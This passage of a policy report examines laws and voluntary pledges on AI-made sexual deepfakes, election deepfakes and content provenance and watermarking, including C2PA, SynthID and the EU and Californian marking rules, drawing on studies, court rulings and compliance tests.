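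The EU went furthest in regulating the tools, adding a ban to the AI Act in 2026. The text that negotiators agreed on in May covers systems sold for making sexual deepfakes and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The second category can include a general-purpose image generator like Grok's. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

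South Korea put the most pressure on individuals. Its existing law punished people who made sexual deepfakes to distribute them. In August 2024, journalists and students exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms where users shared fakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. Within weeks the National Assembly removed the need to prove intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying, storing or watching such material a crime, with up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, the strictest treatment of viewers of any law in the table.

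### Results so far

The best study of the American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers only its first months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three forums around two events. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and on 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, closed after a service provider cut it off.

For each forum, they combined sections devoted to other pornography into a weighted blend whose activity had closely followed that of the deepfake section before the events. They used the blend to predict activity in the deepfake section if the events had not happened. Actual activity exceeded the prediction on all three sites, by an average of 737 posts a week on one forum and 3,294 on the 4chan board.

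Some of this was surely migration from MrDeepfakes. But that site received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its former users would have had to post much more than before to explain the whole rise. On one forum the rise began in March, before either the Act or the closure, and a British regulatory deadline fell in the same month. The study can't separate the effect of the Act from the effect of the closure. It is fair evidence that a new criminal offence did not deter these users. But it ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it provides no evidence about the 48-hour rule.

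*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, suggests one reason. Forum users knew that the Act applied to platforms and to people who share the images, and that people who teach others to make them, promote them or request them could carry on.

American authorities have since begun to act against the sites themselves. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

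The European cases have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. After X fixed a flaw in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part about protecting children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content. The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudify sites still accessible in the EU just after the ban took effect. That was too soon to test the ban, but repeating the count in six months would do so.

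South Korean police recorded 180 deepfake sex crimes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. The increase is weak evidence about whether the stricter law deters anyone, because it came in the year of the Telegram scandal, when more victims came forward and police looked harder. The arrests are more informative, since 548 of the 682 suspects police caught in 2024 were teenagers.

### Censorship, anonymous offenders and services abroad

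Civil-liberties groups object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to remove lawful material. The Act does give platforms a strong reason to do so. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, leaving the image up would carry an expected penalty of about $531 (1% of $53,088), assuming the FTC punished every failure. Deleting it carries almost no legal risk, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. The Act also lacks two safeguards found in American copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes people who send knowingly false notices liable for damages.

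The size of this problem depends on enforcement. If the FTC acted on one failure in a thousand, the expected penalty would be 53 cents, and most of the pressure to delete both lawful posts and real abuse would disappear. Critics also fear that the agency will choose its targets politically, and Trump encouraged that fear in 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law for himself. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the fear is justified, because the Act does not make platforms publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Adding a counter-notice and a reporting duty would place little burden on victims.

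The free-speech objection is stronger against bans on tools. Minnesota passed one, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. The technology writer Masnick (2026) thinks nudify apps deserve public contempt, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment. A law against publishing forged intimate images is narrower, and American courts have upheld several state laws against sharing real ones.

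Another objection is that offenders are anonymous. The Korean arrests suggest that many are easier to identify than they think, and that a large share are schoolchildren, to whom a seven-year maximum sentence is poorly suited. Victims can use the removal duty even without knowing who posted the image.

Foreign services are the hardest to regulate. A law can be enforced against a foreign site only if an authority can reach its operator or something the site depends on. The closure of MrDeepfakes shows how much a site can depend on one supplier, and the American domain seizures and Britain's power to cut off payments exploit the same dependence. But users moved quickly to other sites. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

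### Why pledges could not settle it

The deciding factor for legislation was the limited coverage of voluntary pledges. Even if every company that signed the 2024 pledges had kept them perfectly, nudify sites and people running open models at home would have continued to make sexual deepfakes. The sites had an incentive to stay outside the pledges because they make money from the harm. The severity of that harm, particularly its irreversibility, made it reasonable to legislate without waiting.

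The pledges' record had little influence on the American decision to legislate. Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, three months before the White House announced the pledges, and the House passed it seven months after the announcement. Nobody had evaluated the pledges by then. Lawmakers did not move up the enforcement pyramid step by step, and waiting to see whether the signatories kept their pledges would have taught them little, given who had not signed.

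Grok's case was different because X was a large, identifiable company that already had duties under British and EU law. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only vigorous enforcement of its existing rules. Enforcement may well have been enough for X. But existing law left a gap for the nudify sites, which are too small to fall under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms, and for the standalone Grok app, which fell outside Ofcom's powers.

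It remains uncertain whether legislatures can write a workable rule for tools. Inspectors need only an afternoon to test a site that advertises fake nudes. Deciding whether a general image generator has "reasonable" safeguards is harder, and EU authorities will have to judge figures like the 3% failure rate that Fontana and colleagues measured.

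## Election deepfakes

Election deepfakes do harm mainly by deceiving or persuading voters. That harm is much harder to observe than the harm from sexual deepfakes, which hurt their targets even if nobody believes them. More than 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, and many officials feared that faked candidates would swing results. Technology companies responded with a voluntary accord, and several American states passed laws. Courts have since struck down two of the best-known laws, and researchers have found no major election that a deepfake decided.

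### The Munich accord

Twenty companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (PBS News, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video or images that deceptively fake a candidate or election official, and false information about when, where or how to vote. It leaves out models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

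The signatories made eight commitments, which ran "through 2024". They would assess their own models, work on marking AI-made content, look for deceptive fakes on their platforms, share tools with each other, publish their policies, consult outside groups and help educate the public. The remaining commitment mattered most to voters because it covered what a platform would do with a fake it found. The companies promised only to seek to "appropriately address" it, which might mean no more than adding a label.

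A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked what the companies had done. By then 27 had signed. The center's report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), found that 85% of them gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to ask about their progress, but only 12 answered the center's own request. Across three chances to report, the companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for fact-checking. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without saying what they did.

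These figures measure how much the companies reported, and the center accepted their statements without checking them. The center had little choice, because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit. Nobody can therefore tell whether the accord reduced the number of fakes. Its commitments lapsed before the 2026 American midterm elections, and it did not bind the campaigns and political groups that make election advertisements.

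### What researchers found in 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tracked AI content through the 2024 elections. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports the institute's early finding that only 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 had examples of AI-enabled interference. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that in the summer the institute found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI content during the British general election, and concluded that AI fakes had not meaningfully affected the British, French or European Parliament results. The American presidential campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, though Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes the institute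 as calling even that volume "relatively moderate".

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Samuel Stockwell, who led the work, gave two reasons for the small effect. Only a small part of the misleading material in circulation was AI-generated, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. He also described indirect harm. Some voters could not tell whether genuine material was real, and one British candidate received abuse after people wrongly concluded from a profile picture that the candidate did not exist.

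In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. They estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases.

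They concluded that the supply of fakes did not limit political misinformation, since people who want to believe a claim will accept crude evidence for it. During the American campaign, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, as AI-generated ones. WIRED's list is surely incomplete, as the authors acknowledge. Their cost estimates also concern one fake at a time, so they are less informative about someone who wants to make thousands.

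### From 2025 to the midterms

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily. The bulletin was meant to deceive, but much political use of AI is more open. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

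American campaigns then adopted the technology quickly. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI. By 11 October, its count had reached 220 ads and $137 million in spending (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies that the 2024 total was about $60,000 at most. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party made 90% of the ads. AI ads still accounted for less than 2% of spending on campaign advertising, which was over $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

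Many of the ads were hard to mistake for news footage. An ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. It quoted some of Talarico's actual remarks, and a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. Other ads were less obviously fake. One in Michigan included an invented family photograph of the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed, though it disclosed in writing and speech that it used AI.

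The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports a September count of 164 ads that used AI, 69% of which had no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched for disclaimers to find the ads and could easily miss a well-made fake without one.

In a March Marist University poll, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026). After the midterms, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported little sign that the ads had worked. Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won. But Republicans lost heavily across the country, and Talarico might have won by more without the ads.

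### Whether low harm so far is a guide

The Brennan Center argues that focusing on measurable effects misses slower damage to public trust, and that deceptive tactics will become entrenched while governments wait. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credits AI companies and public policies with helping to protect the 2024 elections. If that is right, harm was low partly because of these precautions, so the low harm is not a reason to drop them.

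The midterms somewhat challenge Frazier's argument. By then the accord had lapsed, and Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users (The Express Tribune, 2026). Spending on AI ads had also risen greatly. If precautions had been the main protection, voters should have been more exposed in 2026. However, the spending figures cover only paid advertising, so they would not show a covert campaign of fakes on social media.

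Small effects are also very hard to detect. If a deepfake moved one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by one percentage point, enough to reverse a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, an experiment would need about 157,000 people who saw the fake and as many who did not. Counts of viral fakes would not reveal it. Stockwell adds that the danger may be greater in local elections, where voters have weaker loyalties and there are fewer fact-checkers.

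The evidence shows that deepfakes have not had the large effects that people feared in 2024, but leaves open whether they have had small ones. The same is true of ordinary misleading advertisements, which American law mostly tolerates. Deepfakes may also cause harms that don't involve false belief. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) quotes one expert who fears that politicians will dismiss genuine footage as fake, and another who says that an ad can leave an emotional impression on viewers who know it is synthetic.

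### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American case occurred on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him.

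The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls and broadcasting, needed no new statute. A 1991 law already banned most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February the FCC ruled that a voice generated by AI counts as artificial. The ruling closed off a possible argument that the law would not cover future calls in which software holds a live conversation. It made little difference to Kramer's call, which the law already covered because it was a recording.

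In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller ID, because the calls had appeared to come from the phone of a former state party chair. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, which were 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had told the court that he wanted to warn the country about AI. The defence also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it and Biden was not on the ballot. Those circumstances are so unusual that the verdict provides little guidance for future cases. Kramer also said that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

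Authorities were therefore able to act under existing law within weeks, though the man responsible has been punished less than the headline figure suggests. The law covered what he did because he used the telephone. Federal election law forbids a candidate's campaign from posing as its opponent's, and the Federal Election Commission confirmed in September 2024 that this applies to AI. An attack ad that names its real sponsor does not break that rule, even if everything the opponent does in it is invented.

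### State laws in court

States tried to fill this gap. By October 2026, Solender counted four states that prohibited some political deepfakes and 27 more that required disclosure. The table compares three American laws with South Korea's.

| Law | Who must obey it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Anyone who knowingly shares the content with malice | Materially deceptive election content, mainly in the 120 days before a vote |
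| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large online platforms | Obliges them to block or label such content after a report |
| Minnesota's deepfake statute (2023) | Anyone | Sharing a realistic deepfake without the subject's consent to influence an election, in set periods before a vote |
| South Korea's election law (in force since January 2024) | Anyone | Realistic deepfakes used for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote |

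In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed California's election deepfake bills. Kohls sued immediately, in the case now called *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

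Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects many false statements, as the Supreme Court held in 2012 when it overturned a law against lying about military medals. Because AB 2839 singled out speech by its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was important but found the law far too broad. It covered content that was merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and it let anyone who believed they had been deceived sue. He reasoned that opponents could answer a fake with the truth, and that people with a real injury could already sue for defamation.

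The law allowed parody with a label, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. He held that requiring platforms to remove users' posts did this, so he did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. A state could not fix such a law by rewriting its definitions, because only Congress can change Section 230.

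Minnesota's law is harsher in one respect, because a candidate convicted under it can forfeit the nomination or office. Kohls challenged this law too, joined by state legislator Mary Franson. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it. She held that the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so Kohls's labelled parodies were not at risk, and that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. She also excluded a statement by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited articles that an AI system had invented.

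None of this decided whether the law is constitutional. X filed its own suit in April 2025, arguing that the statute violates both the First Amendment and Section 230. Minnesota's definition is narrower than California's, which should help the state, but the law still punishes political speech based on its content. Mendez's decisions do not bind courts in Minnesota.

### South Korea's ban

South Korea's constitution lets the legislature limit free expression when the public welfare requires it, and the courts review such limits with a proportionality test. The country's ban on election deepfakes is accordingly much wider than any that has survived in the United States. In the 90 days before a vote, nobody may campaign with a realistic deepfake, even if it is labeled and flatters their own candidate. Before that period, labeled deepfakes are allowed. Breaking the ban carries up to seven years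 in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

The ban is simple to apply, because officials do not have to prove that a video was false, harmful or malicious. It also forbids harmless uses. In 2022, Yoon Suk Yeol's winning presidential campaign answered voters' questions through an openly artificial version of him, which the law would now prohibit in the three months before an election.

South Korea's election commission recorded 388 violations of the country's deepfake ban around the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 around the presidential election of June 2025. The strict law and its heavy penalties did not keep fakes out of either campaign. The rise does not show that the ban failed, however, because better tools and closer monitoring could both explain it.

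### Why a workable rule was the obstacle

The accord did badly on most of the seven questions. It left out the campaigns that make the ads, and campaigns have no incentive to give up an ad they think works. Outsiders could not verify its results, and its record consists of incomplete reports by the companies themselves. Those answers would normally favour legislation.

The case against broad bans on election deepfakes in the United States rested mainly on the difficulty of writing a workable rule. Weak evidence of harm from 2024 and 2026 also counted against bans, because a state needs strong evidence to restrict political speech. Courts have been more willing to uphold laws against sharing real intimate images, where the victim is usually a private person and the image adds nothing to public debate. South Korea faced a similar threat with similar evidence, but its constitution allowed it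 to ban far more.

Narrower rules have better prospects in the United States. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how and when to vote, which would cover a fake announcement that a polling station had closed. It has also upheld disclosure rules for political advertising. California's third law of 2024, AB 2355, is a disclosure rule that requires political committees to say when an ad uses AI. Kohls's case did not include it. Georgia has no such requirement, so a Republican group could show an AI-generated Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments without telling viewers the scenes were fake.

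## Content provenance and watermarking

Rules that make a campaign disclose its use of AI depend on the campaign's honesty. Engineers have tried to get around this by building AI tools that mark whatever they produce, so that a voter, a journalist or a social network could check an image without trusting the person who posted it. The main techniques are a signed record attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content.

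### A signed record: C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. It publishes an open standard, which people also call C2PA, for recording where a file came from. The record works like this:

1. When a tool creates or edits an image, it writes a short note of what it did, including whether AI took part.
2. The tool calculates a code from the image and adds it to the note. StopNCII's codes barely change when someone edits a picture lightly, but this kind of code changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
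3. The tool signs the note with the company's secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.
4. Anyone can check the file with free software, which recalculates the code and tests the signature. If the image or the note has changed since signing, the check fails.

An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed note and keeps the earlier ones, so a file can carry its whole history.

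The signature proves who signed the note and that nobody has changed it, but not that a photograph shows what its caption claims. The bigger practical weakness is that the note travels alongside the picture and is easy to lose. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that social networks often strip such data on upload to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Afterwards, the file looks the same as one that never had a note.

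### A hidden signal: SynthID

A watermark changes the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system, Google DeepMind's SynthID. After an image generator finishes a picture, one program changes it too slightly for people to notice. A second program, trained to recognise those changes, gives any picture a score, and Google counts the picture as watermarked if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, Google gets fewer false alarms but misses more watermarked pictures.

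Google used 10,000 photographs to test a version of the watermark that it offers to partner companies, applying 30 kinds of everyday change such as compression and colour adjustment. It set the threshold so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 would cause a false alarm. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarked images, while the best rival found 90.62%. With every change at its most severe, Google's detector found 99.72%. Google ran these tests on its own product, and they cover ordinary handling, not deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark. The team says that perfect security is impossible and that it aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

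Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a platform checks many images. Suppose it checks a million, of which 10,000 carry the watermark. At the rates above, the detector would find 9,998 of the watermarked images and wrongly flag about 990 of the others, so 9% of its alarms would be false.

A text watermark relies on word choice. A language model often has two words that would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) developed this method, and *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains a version of it.

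In a simplified version with two equally good words at each choice, text from another writer would match the key at about half the choices by luck. The chance of matching all 20 choices is about one in a million. If someone edits the text so that only 16 still match, the evidence is much weaker, because luck produces 16 or more matches about 0.6% of the time. Detection is therefore unreliable for short passages, and also for facts and computer code, where usually only one answer is right.

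Each company's detector generally recognises only that company's marks, so a negative result from Google's detector does not show whether someone made the image with a different tool. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends linking a watermark to a C2PA record, so that if a platform strips the record, a checker can use the watermark to recover it.

### Why one company's labels are worth little

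A label on an AI image is useful by itself. Most people also want to know whether an unlabeled image is genuine, and a missing label is better evidence of this when more AI images are labeled.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, half are AI-made and half are genuine photographs with no labels. If 40% of the AI images have labels, 300 do not, so the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5%. If 95% have labels, 25 do not, and the chance falls to 25 ÷ 525, or 4.8%.

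| Share of AI images with labels | AI images without labels | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 450 | 47.4% |
| 40% | 300 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 250 | 33.3% |
| 85% | 75 | 13.0% |
| 95% | 25 | 4.8% |

Now suppose one company makes a tenth of all AI images and starts labelling them all. If it is the first to do so, the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made falls by less than three percentage points. If 85% of AI images already have labels when it starts, the chance falls by about eight points. The first companies to label therefore reduce this chance the least, and the benefit goes to everyone who looks at images online.

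The company bears the costs of marking its output. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many customers want AI images that show no sign of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. Developers do have one selfish reason to mark their output, since models trained on AI-made content tend to get worse and a mark helps developers filter it out. But a secret mark that only the developer can read would serve that purpose equally well.

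### What companies did before the laws

Leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. To measure how far such marking had spread, Rijsbosch and colleagues chose 50 image generators that ranked high in Google searches, Apple's App Store or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images on each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then examined the files, the companies' documentation and any published code.

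Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 relied on data attached to the file, which is easy to remove. Eight of the ten generators whose developer also built the underlying model added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Marks often disappeared when one company built its product on another's model. Nine generators added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases for a fee.

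The 38% is a share of products, and the largest products were more likely to add marks, so the share of AI images with marks was probably higher. The researchers may also have missed some watermarks, because companies such as Meta had not released the software needed to detect theirs.

A mark does little for ordinary viewers unless the platform reads it and shows a label. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

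Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures began with the generators, since Meta did not seem to add C2PA records to images from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Results were much better when the generator added the records. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

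These were easy cases, because the tools came from companies that had publicly supported marking and the person posting was not trying to fool anyone. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them internally without showing users a label.

### The laws that followed

By 2026 the European Union, California, China and India had all made some form of marking compulsory. They differ most in what they require of platforms.

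| | In force | AI companies must | Platforms must |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden data to files | Check for the hidden data and label AI content |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Label AI content and embed lasting data about its origin | If large, ask users to declare AI content and check the answers |
| European Union | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Mark text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Nothing specific under the AI Act |
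| California | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | Hide a record in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool | Show provenance data to users, from 2027 |

China's measures place duties on both AI tools and platforms. A platform that finds hidden data marking a post as AI-made must label it as such. If that data is missing, the platform must still label the post as possibly AI-made when the user says they used AI, or otherwise as suspected AI content if the platform finds signs of it. India's rules also apply to both tools and platforms. A 2025 draft would have required the label to cover a tenth of an image, but the final version requires only that it be prominent.

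#### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, which make AI systems available, to mark what their systems generate. Deployers, which use the systems, must tell people when they publish a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest that no editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. The penalty is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

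The Act does not name a technique. That detail is in a code of practice, published in June 2026, which independent experts drafted with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains its main commitments. Because no single technique is reliable enough, providers normally add at least two marks, a signed record and a hidden watermark. Text that is not in a file needs only one mark, because it has nowhere to store a record. Providers also have to offer a detector, usually free, and promise not to sell tools for removing marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make it possible for one company's detector to work with another's watermarks. The code does not mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says no other technology meets the code's description of the signed record.

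Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds everyone it covers. A company that signs can rely on the code's measures to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to convince national authorities, possibly in several countries, that its own method is adequate. This comes close to co-regulation and gives companies a reason to sign that the earlier pledges lacked. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Resemble AI, one of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested.

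#### California's SB 942

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. The law applied at first to generators with more than a million monthly users. The chairs of the European group that wrote the provider rules said the California law had helped them define those rules, so a company can largely meet both with one system.

Eight weeks after the law took effect, California amended it with SB 1000, which applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers small companies too. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. Hidden records must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Minor changes such as cropping no longer count as AI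 editing.

Further duties begin in 2027 and 2028 for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. State authorities enforce the Act, and individuals cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Utah has a similar law and that Washington's takes effect in February 2027.

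### Early compliance

Ten days after the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS published a check of 13 companies that generate images, video or audio and met California's original size threshold. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

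The result shows a slow start, but not necessarily seven breaches of European law, because systems already on sale had until 2 December to add marks. California's duty applied at once. Other tests have found weaknesses in existing detectors. A Reuters test in July found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, according to EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. Meta said the tool was a preview.

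Companies have nevertheless changed their products. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, although it competes with Google, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. Anthropic says it added its text watermark to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe, so the European rule also affects users elsewhere. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of its older models if a customer changes certain settings.

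### The case against mandates

Critics argue that legislatures have made an immature technology compulsory. Citing Microsoft's research, The Decoder says new laws assume the methods are more reliable than they currently are. Microsoft also warns of attacks that make a real photograph look synthetic, or the reverse. A compulsory system could make such attacks more damaging, because people would have learned to trust the marks. The laws partly address these concerns by requiring only what is technically feasible, and the European code does so by requiring two marks.

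Marking content only partly meets Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes. Engineers can improve an existing technical core, and anyone can count how many images a detector misses. But marking alone does not provide most of the solution, because platforms must also display the result and viewers must understand it.

Open models pose a harder problem because a person who downloads and runs one can usually leave out the marking step. Article 50 does not exempt open-source systems, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark on images from any of the five popular open models they ran through Hugging Face's standard interface. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, California requires the developer to act within 72 hours, but it does not require developers to look for such cases.

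If unmarked open models made a tenth of all AI images in the earlier example, then even perfect labelling of the rest would leave a 9% chance that an unlabelled image was AI-made. That tenth would probably include many of the most deceptive images, because people who intend to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks. A deceptive image might become more believable as labelling spreads, since viewers would have more reason to trust images without labels.

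Signing content can also threaten privacy, because a C2PA signature relies on a certificate that can identify the signer. This could endanger someone who photographs police violence. The danger is greater for cameras than for AI generators, since a generator's certificate need only name the company. Microsoft has released a prototype that protects a signer's identity while keeping the record verifiable. SB 1000 generally bars checking tools from revealing personal information, and Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user.

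Some writers feared that watermarks would make AI text worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European rules on marking, replied that quality suffers only in passages shorter than about 150 words. In a live test, users of Google's Gemini rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

The hardest question is whether labels change what people believe. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, some of them labeled as written by AI. Nearly everyone who saw the label believed it, but the labeled messages changed opinions about as much as the unlabeled ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an AI label made people trust a news headline less even when it was true.

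These experiments weaken the claim that labels will protect voters from persuasion. The findings are less relevant to people who use marks as evidence, such as a journalist checking a leaked photograph or a bank checking a document. Kovalchuk (2026) similarly argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the European rules can improve accountability but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference or political division.

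### How coverage decided the case

Of the seven questions, coverage provided the strongest reason for a law. A company that keeps a pledge to filter out sexual deepfakes prevents some harm whatever its competitors do, but marking depends on wide coverage. If half of all images are AI-generated, marking 40% of those lowers the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%. Voluntary schemes tend to stall at this stage because joining costs something and achieves little, whereas a legal duty moves many companies past it at the same time.

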